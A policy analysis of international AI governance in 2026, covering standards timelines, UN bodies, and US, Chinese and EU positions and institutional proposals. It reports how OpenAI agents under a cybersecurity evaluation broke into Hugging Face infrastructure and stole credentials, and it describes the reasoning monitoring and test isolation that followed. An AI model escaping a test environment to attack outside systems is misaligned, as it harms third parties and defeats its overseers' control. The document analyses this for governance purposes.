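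The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". European standards bodies can write harmonised standards for this requirement, but none exists yet for evaluating frontier models. Until one does, developers can rely on the code of practice. An international test for biological misuse or loss of control could become the basis for a harmonised standard, and this is probably the most direct legal route from international standards work to a frontier developer.

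### Three years for a standard, a few months for a model

ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication, though it also offers faster schedules, including one of 18 months. In 2026 the leading developers have tended to release a stronger model every two or three months. OpenAI, for instance, had GPT-5.6 Sol in July and by late August was preparing a more capable class of models called Astra.

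A developer that releases a model every two to three months would release 12 to 18 models during a 36-month ISO project. The Panel found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that trend continued for *m* months, the length would grow by a factor of between 2<sup>*m*/7</sup> and 2<sup>*m*/4</sup>.

| Process | Duration | Releases by one developer | Growth in task length |
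|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the EU code of practice | 9 months | 3 to 4 | 2 to 5 times |
| EU deferral of the first high-risk duties | 16 months | 5 to 8 | 5 to 16 times |
| Fast ISO project | 18 months | 6 to 9 | 6 to 23 times |
| Usual ISO project | 36 months | 12 to 18 | 35 to 512 times |
| EN 18286, from request to legal effect | 41 months | 13 to 20 | 58 to 1,200 times |

The range for a usual ISO project is wide because small differences in the doubling time compound over three years. A system that could complete a one-hour task when the committee started might manage a 35-hour or a 512-hour task by the end. Neither number is a forecast, since the trend could slow down or speed up, and a model's danger does not rise in exact proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete. But even at the low end, a committee that designed its test around one-hour tasks would publish a test that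 was far too easy.

In the EU, late standards contributed to a delay in the law that relied on them. The Commission asked for standards for high-risk AI in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July 2026, and by then legislators had decided to postpone the first group of high-risk duties by 16 months. Companies had also lobbied hard for a delay, but enforcing detailed technical duties would have been awkward while providers lacked an agreed way of meeting them.

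Legislators did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models in the same way. These duties started to apply in August 2025, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later. The code of practice made this easier, because the experts wrote it in about nine months, roughly a quarter of the time an ordinary ISO project takes. However, the code gives companies less legal certainty than a harmonised standard would, and the EU's chosen experts had more control over it than national standards organisations have over an ISO text. Accepting these drawbacks for the sake of speed was probably right, because the subject changes so quickly.

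A defender of standards bodies could reply that definitions and process standards age much more slowly than tests. A list of difficult questions may be useless within a year, but a requirement to test a model with the same tools its users will have should remain sensible for a long time. So should requirements to record every attempt, keep evaluators independent of the team that built the model, and decide before testing what result would delay a release. A committee could put these requirements in a standard and let government institutes update the test tasks every few months.

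This reply is largely right, and it suggests where UN coordination could help most. Its weakness is that people can also get definitions wrong. SC 42 published its AI vocabulary in 2022 and soon needed an amendment for generative AI. Less than ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI's agents exposed a problem with California's definition of a critical safety incident. Legislators had drawn the definition too narrowly, and the technology had hardly outgrown it in that time.

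### The Hugging Face breach at each step

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI addressed the break-in at Hugging Face in a brief of 21 September 2026. In the press release, the panel suggested that keeping AI safe may now concern countries' shared security as well as how companies are run. This argument is useful for governments that had regarded the incident as one American company's problem. But the brief cannot have caused OpenAI's main changes, because OpenAI had announced them by 26 August, almost four weeks earlier. OpenAI published its own technical report that day, as did METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems.

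UN influence stopped there. No UN body had supplied a shared definition of an AI incident, and the authorities and organisations that assessed the Hugging Face breach reached different conclusions. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classed the breach as an incident because it directly harmed property and an organisation's assets, though the monitor's entries do not represent the OECD's official views. Jonathan Snow, a Californian official, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

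One reason is that SB 53 covers a limited set of incidents, some only if they happen outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test. Lawmakers had also weakened a provision so that companies must report hacking only when it causes physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*. As a result, agents could break into another company and steal its credentials without the developer having to tell the state.

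OpenAI notified the EU of this incident, but lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required it to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report, because the Act's definition of a serious incident refers to outcomes such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

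The original plan of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI might not have settled the question either. The body wanted governments to use the policy dialogue to voluntarily share incidents that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". This breach might not have qualified, because the two companies contained it themselves. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, makes the better suggestion that developers report near misses and that the rules cover training, evaluation and internal use. Governments could agree on such a definition of a reportable incident at the Dialogue in May 2027 without knowing how to test a frontier model.

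OpenAI wrote the new requirements itself and cites no international standard as a basis for them. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and evaluations in which they use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its test environments.

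OpenAI's rules are sensible, but another company could not easily adopt them because OpenAI defines the threshold by comparison with its own product. A regulator would need a definition that does not depend on one company's models, such as a score on an agreed test. Writing such a definition is ordinary work for a standards committee, and it would help governments compare what different developers mean by a "highly capable" model.

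A process standard might also have helped before the breach. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of many models during training and staff use, but not during these evaluations. It found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In later tests, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. Requiring developers to extend existing safeguards to internal tests would therefore have addressed much of the problem, and the requirement would not have gone out of date with the next model. But developers sometimes need to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so the requirement would have to allow this under tighter isolation.

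Legislators have not yet closed the gap. Laws in New York and Illinois will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours from the start of 2027, but Fischer and Presta note that these laws use essentially the same definition of an incident as California. They found that no breakout so far had clearly met that definition. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to controls and audits, but neither the accord nor the state laws came from the UN.

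The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, got some access because OpenAI invited them. They could examine the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI staff had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and fixes had worked. The Panel then relied on their findings and on the companies' disclosures. California might have had more information if Newsom had not vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required annual outside audits. GovAI points out that even the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation.

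The EU has nevertheless gone furthest in asking for information. Its AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as the first test of the rules. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all.

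If the AI Office establishes that a developer breached the Act, it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's sale in the EU. California's attorney general has also opened an investigation, but the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in the original draft. A $1 million fine would be minor for a company of OpenAI's size.

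The largest consequence so far is one that OpenAI imposed on itself. It paused some of its training and, in August, was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and reward. The company did this without a UN finding, a standard or an order from a regulator. But OpenAI also decides when the evidence is good enough to resume, and a competitor that had suffered no public embarrassment might see no reason to pause.

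Courts could impose consequences that companies do not control, but the law is also unsettled. The main US anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, which is hard to apply when no person chose an AI agent's actions. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps in legal liability, especially for model developers.

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the Panel made this worse by treating the breach mainly as a failure to align a model and sidelining corporate liability, which has a long record in other industries. The criticism is fair about the brief's emphasis, although the Panel also blamed basic cybersecurity failures. The Panel could take up liability in a later brief without recommending a law, for example by comparing how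 courts in different countries treat harm that an AI agent causes when nobody told it to.

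## What major governments want, and proposals for stronger international powers

National governments hold most of the powers over frontier developers that UN bodies lack, and could lend some to an international institution. The United States opposes this. China supports a larger role for the UN but is also building its own AI organisation. The European Union wants common rules, while many developing countries care more about getting the means to use AI.

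### The American position

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He likened people who fear that AI will kill everyone to those who warn about climate change, according to Borenstein (*Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He also promised not to stifle AI, which he called "bigger than the industrial revolution", and said the United States would watch it closely through its Department of Justice (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

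Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took the same position at the Security Council the next day. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He wanted allies and partners to share in the benefits. At the Geneva Dialogue in July, according to Tanner and colleagues, another White House official, Katie Strickland, had emphasised economic growth, AI adoption and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

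The United States argues that AI will bring enormous gains, that American companies are ahead, and that an international authority would slow them down. When it voted against the list of Panel members, its delegate added that authoritarian governments might influence such an authority. This position makes sense if the main danger is falling behind, but it is weaker if the danger is that American companies will race each other to release something unsafe, because without an international authority only American authorities could stop them.

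The United States cooperates on AI when it sets the terms. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. By the end of June 2026 the partnership had 24 signatories. At that month's summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a "pro-growth" approach. Some participants in the closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer without a public roadmap. Many of its signatories wanted reassurance that they could still use American frontier models, because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

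### China's two tracks

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that forced countries to take sides, and recommended open-source models, which Chinese companies often release. China also voted for the Panel's members and has long wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance.

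China is also promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai a year later. It will probably have its headquarters there. Chinese officials describe it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, build their own AI industries and narrow the "intelligence gap".

Speakers in the same closed discussion noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and described the launch as more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. With 29 members, the organisation cannot replace the UN, but it could affect standards if its members agreed on a common position before close votes in ISO.

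China is already active in the standards bodies and has led the drafting of 78 international AI standards, according to *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026) in 南方都市报 (Southern Metropolis Daily). That would be two-thirds of the 117 standards that the Advisory Body counted in 2024, but less than a tenth of the documents in the joint database. We can't work out China's share, or how fast it is growing, without knowing what the newspaper counted. The standards cover subjects such as data governance and how people interact with machines, which are useful but far from a test for dangerous abilities.

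A Chinese testing project may matter more. At ITU's summit in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate large models. If laboratories outside China join, the project could produce shared testing methods sooner than a standards committee would. However, American developers are unlikely to hand over unreleased models.

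### Europe and the countries that put capacity first

The European Union has the strictest rules for frontier models and would like other countries to move in the same direction. In Geneva, the Commission's Roberto Viola asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU has an interest in common rules because its companies face costs that competitors elsewhere can avoid. Its support for common rules did not stop it from joining the American-led Pax Silica in June.

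Some European leaders would go further. France convened the Security Council meeting, where its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that the world must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development.

In the consultations before Geneva, developing countries had mostly asked instead for capacity-building, which governments ranked first. The South Centre (2026) told the Dialogue that governments needed to carry out their existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress. This complaint is reasonable because governments had dropped the target for an AI fund from the Compact, and a country with no money for computers or trained staff gains little from another declaration.

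Some of these countries have also raised concerns about safety. President Lula of Brazil called for regulation of AI and large technology companies at the General Assembly, and Liberia's ambassador warned the Security Council that hesitating now could lead to a catastrophe. These countries do not all align with one power. Costa Rica and El Salvador both helped lead the UN's work on AI and joined Pax Silica in the same summer. Belonging to several groups is a sensible way for a small country to keep its access to technology whichever power pulls ahead.

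### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed to hold government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. But the introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted by Stanford University, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

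Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first talks took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House announced the AI agreement three days after Trump's speech at the UN. His administration evidently objects much more to giving an international body authority over AI than to negotiating with a rival.

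If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick warning from Washington through the incident channel could prevent them from retaliating. But American officials can only pass on what they know, and California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The channel would work much better if developers had to report such incidents promptly.

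The terms are also vague. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one covers "SI incidents" and the Chinese one "AI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, but most researchers use that term for systems far more capable than people. Neither announcement defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

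Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he emphasised that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention testing.

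The leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump had been reluctant to add any in September, so this was a change, at least in tone. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. The United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit, and Bessent still called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

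These talks could make the UN's work less important. If the two countries with most of the frontier developers settle the problems that worry them most, they will have less reason to negotiate with 191 others. The channel as announced does not provide for warning a third country, even though an escaped agent could just as easily attack a hospital in Kenya. On military AI, the talks do not replace any work by the Dialogue or the Panel, because governments excluded that subject from both.

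But the case that the UN needs such talks is stronger. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). The history of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty partly supports this view. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty in 1967. Other governments won changes on disarmament and on access to civilian nuclear technology, and the General Assembly endorsed the result in 1968.

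If China and the United States agreed on a definition of a serious AI incident, it could follow the same route, starting at the Dialogue in May 2027. So far, their talks have produced too little detail to replace the UN's work or give it much to build on. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Inspectors on the nuclear model

Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that Trump and Guterres both pushed people to take sides. He thought the interesting debate was about which mechanisms would provide control over powerful AI systems. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI decided against recommending an AI agency but drew lessons from how existing institutions get states to comply.

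The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the most intrusive of these institutions. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check that it has not diverted any material to weapons. If they find a violation, the agency can report the state to the Security Council. In return for accepting inspections, states get help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The Advisory Body counted 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements.

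An AI version would require states to declare their largest data centres and training runs. Inspectors could then check whether a developer had carried out the required tests or was training a model it had not declared. States would have to sign a treaty, require their companies to admit inspectors, and accept that foreign inspectors might see commercial and military secrets.

The Advisory Body's main objection was that AI is much harder to track and control than nuclear energy. Nuclear programmes depend on specific materials, which governments largely control, and the weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide. AI is mostly privately owned, and people can use it for almost anything.

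A supporter of inspections could reply that the largest training runs do have a physical footprint, because they need huge numbers of specialised chips. Most of the computing power in the largest known clusters is in the United States and China, so inspectors could start with a fairly small number of sites. This is a good argument for inspecting training, but inspections would work less well after training, because someone can copy a finished model's files and run it on far fewer chips.

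An AI agency modelled closely on the IAEA would also place the fewest demands on the countries where inspections mattered most. The IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreements are for states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. Offering technical help in return for accepting inspections would appeal to countries with little AI, but not to those that already lead.

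The IAEA's inspectors also mainly look for secret weapons work. The agency publishes safety standards for reactors, but states generally do not have to follow them. Checking that a company has properly tested a frontier model is more like checking reactor safety than searching for secret weapons work, so even the IAEA is a weaker precedent for compulsory safety standards than its reputation suggests.

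### Access to markets, as in aviation

Civil aviation enforces its standards more gently. Experts from industry and government develop safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and national regulators apply them to airlines and aircraft. ICAO and some governments audit those regulators. A plane from New York can therefore land in Geneva without a new safety audit, but a country can close its airspace to an airline from a state with poor oversight.

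Participating countries would accept approvals of frontier models from one another's regulators, as in the mutual recognition that Costa Rica proposed in Geneva, and would keep unapproved models off their markets. This would require an agreed test, regulators competent to apply it, and governments willing to block a model that their citizens and companies wanted.

The comparison with aviation has limits, which the Advisory Body acknowledged. Aircraft technology is well established, and regulators can easily tell a passenger jet from a fighter, whereas a school and an army can use the same general-purpose AI model. An aeroplane also has to land somewhere, but a model can reach users through the internet from a country that never approved it, or as a free download.

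The best response is that frontier developers need paying customers. A government can ban companies from selling an unapproved model or building it into their products, and the EU can already restrict sales under the AI Act. This threat is credible from a market as large as the EU, but much less so from a small country. The Pax Silica signatories who sought reassurance about American models were themselves worried about losing access. Small countries would have to act together, and even then they could do little about open-weight models already on people's computers.

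### Peer review, as in the fight against money laundering

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has no treaty and no inspectors with legal powers. Experts from several countries review another country's laws and how well they work, then publish a report with ratings. The task force also publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere treat business with those countries as riskier, so governments want to get off the list.

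Reviewers could start assessing countries' AI oversight without an agreed test for dangerous abilities. They could ask whether a country requires developers to report incidents, whether anyone independent examines frontier models before release, and whether the authorities have ever punished a breach. States would have to answer frankly, let the reviewers in, and allow them to publish embarrassing findings. Governments would give up less under this proposal than under the other institutional proposals.

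The proposal's weakness is that a bad report may not harm the country it covers. Insurers and large customers might react to a poor AI rating, but no group of companies would react as automatically as banks do to a poor financial rating. The United States would have particularly little to fear, because most countries want its models whatever its rating.

Experience in finance suggests that peer review can influence even the United States, but slowly and not always permanently. In 2016 reviewers criticised the country for letting people conceal their ownership of companies. Congress later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and listed compliance with international standards among its reasons. The requirement took effect in 2024, but a year later the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

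### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Robert Trager and colleagues combined several of these ideas in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or individual models. It would set minimum standards for how a state oversees civilian AI, then check whether the state's laws and regulators met them. Each state would remain responsible for supervising its own developers.

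Certified states would enforce the standards through trade, by banning imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other essential inputs to those jurisdictions, and the organisation could make both measures a condition of certification. A state would then have to regulate its developers to keep its access to the market, and help pressure states that did not regulate theirs.

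Such import bans would be difficult to enforce. If an engineer used an AI model to design one part of a washing machine, a customs officer would have no way of knowing. Importing countries could start with AI services and chips, which are easier to trace than all the goods made with the help of AI.

The bigger difficulty is that the scheme depends on the largest markets and developers taking part. The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models, so the United States might fail a demanding standard, and few countries would stop trading with it if it did. The United States could more easily meet a low initial standard, such as an incident reporting law and independent testing. The certificate would be worth less at first, but the organisation could raise the requirements as governments gained confidence in one another.

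### Agreed red lines

A red line bans something specific, whatever its benefits. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the Panel, announced the call at the General Assembly. A global agreement by then looks very unlikely, though the understanding in Shenzhen on military decisions is a partial red line between two countries.

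Some frontier developers want governments to set such limits, though they can still release models in the meantime. At the Security Council meeting in September, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, asked world leaders to agree not to let AI build biological weapons. He also wanted them to find ways to verify what models can do and to set common standards for testing and for handling misuse and loss of control. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

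For a red line to work, governments would need to define the forbidden act, ban it in their own laws and be able to detect violations. Critics usually object that a ban without monitoring restrains only those who would have complied anyway. One answer is that verification can be added after a ban. Governments prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war in 1925 and agreed on a full ban with verification in 1993. But that took 68 years, and leading AI developers now release stronger models every few months.

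A better precedent may be the limits scientists placed on gene-splicing in 1975. These limits tied the level of containment to an experiment's estimated risk, and essentially prohibited the most dangerous experiments where scientists could not guarantee containment. A similar rule for AI could forbid developers from testing agents with strong hacking abilities on any system connected to the internet. An outsider could check the connections without first determining how dangerous the agent was, and the rule would have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

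### A forum for every country or for a few

All of these proposals raise the question of who should take part. Universal forums include the countries affected by the results, while smaller ones can focus on the states where frontier developers are based. But most of the small groups now working on AI include only one of the two leading powers.

| Forum | Members | US and China | Work on frontier models or AI safety |
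|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly and the Dialogue | 193 | Both | Created the Panel, but has no agreed tests or incident rules |
| UN Security Council | 15 | Both, with vetoes | Heard from three AI executives in September 2026 |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both | Britain plans to seek global safety standards in 2027 |
| US–China talks | 2 | Both | An incident channel with few public details |
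| Network of government AI institutes | 10 at its founding | US only | Joint tests of the same model |
| G7 | 7, with the EU taking part | US only | A voluntary reporting framework |
| Pax Silica | 24 | US only | Mainly supply chains |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | China only | A founding agreement |

The main arguments for small groups are speed and authority over developers. The institutes' network has already compared test results, which the UN has not attempted. The Compact, negotiated among all member states, lost most of its passages on AI safety within a few months. Adding more countries would not have given negotiators more power over OpenAI or Anthropic, which are subject first to American law.

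Small groups do not always get results, though. The G7's leaders passed over their own reporting framework in June, and the United States and China have not explained their incident channel. The institutes can work quickly partly because they do not set binding rules. A group of rivals that tried to limit releases could easily take as long as the UN.

Governments have less reason to enforce rules they had no say in, and supporters of universal membership point out that participation in existing initiatives is uneven. The Advisory Body found that 48 of 54 African countries and 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group had joined none of the seven initiatives it examined, while all 29 countries in the Western group had joined at least one.

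Covering many countries also matters for practical reasons. If only a few countries have rules, a developer can move some of its work elsewhere, and criminals can run an open-weight model from almost anywhere. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that none of its members could contain the threat alone. This argument is strongest for incident reporting and tracking misuse, but weaker for testing before release, because today a handful of governments could cover nearly all frontier models.

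Some successful arrangements began small and grew. The money-laundering task force started with the G7 and a few other members, and more than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its standards. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1987, and every UN member state eventually joined. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members comply. Companies could replace the banned chemicals, so complying was much easier than giving up a frontier model would be.

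These examples support starting with the states that host frontier developers, as long as both the United States and China take part, and offering other countries money and a real say in later rules. Developing countries would have little reason to join a system designed around other countries' companies unless they received money, and if they had no say in the rules, the system would look to them like the exclusive club that China already accuses the West of building.

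The G20 may come closest to the right size. Its members created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to monitor risks to the global financial system, and the Advisory Body thought a similar body might eventually be useful for AI. Such a board could collect incident reports and warn governments about dangerous trends without a new treaty. Britain will have a year to seek agreement on its standards, but the G20 works by consensus, so the Trump administration would have to accept them.
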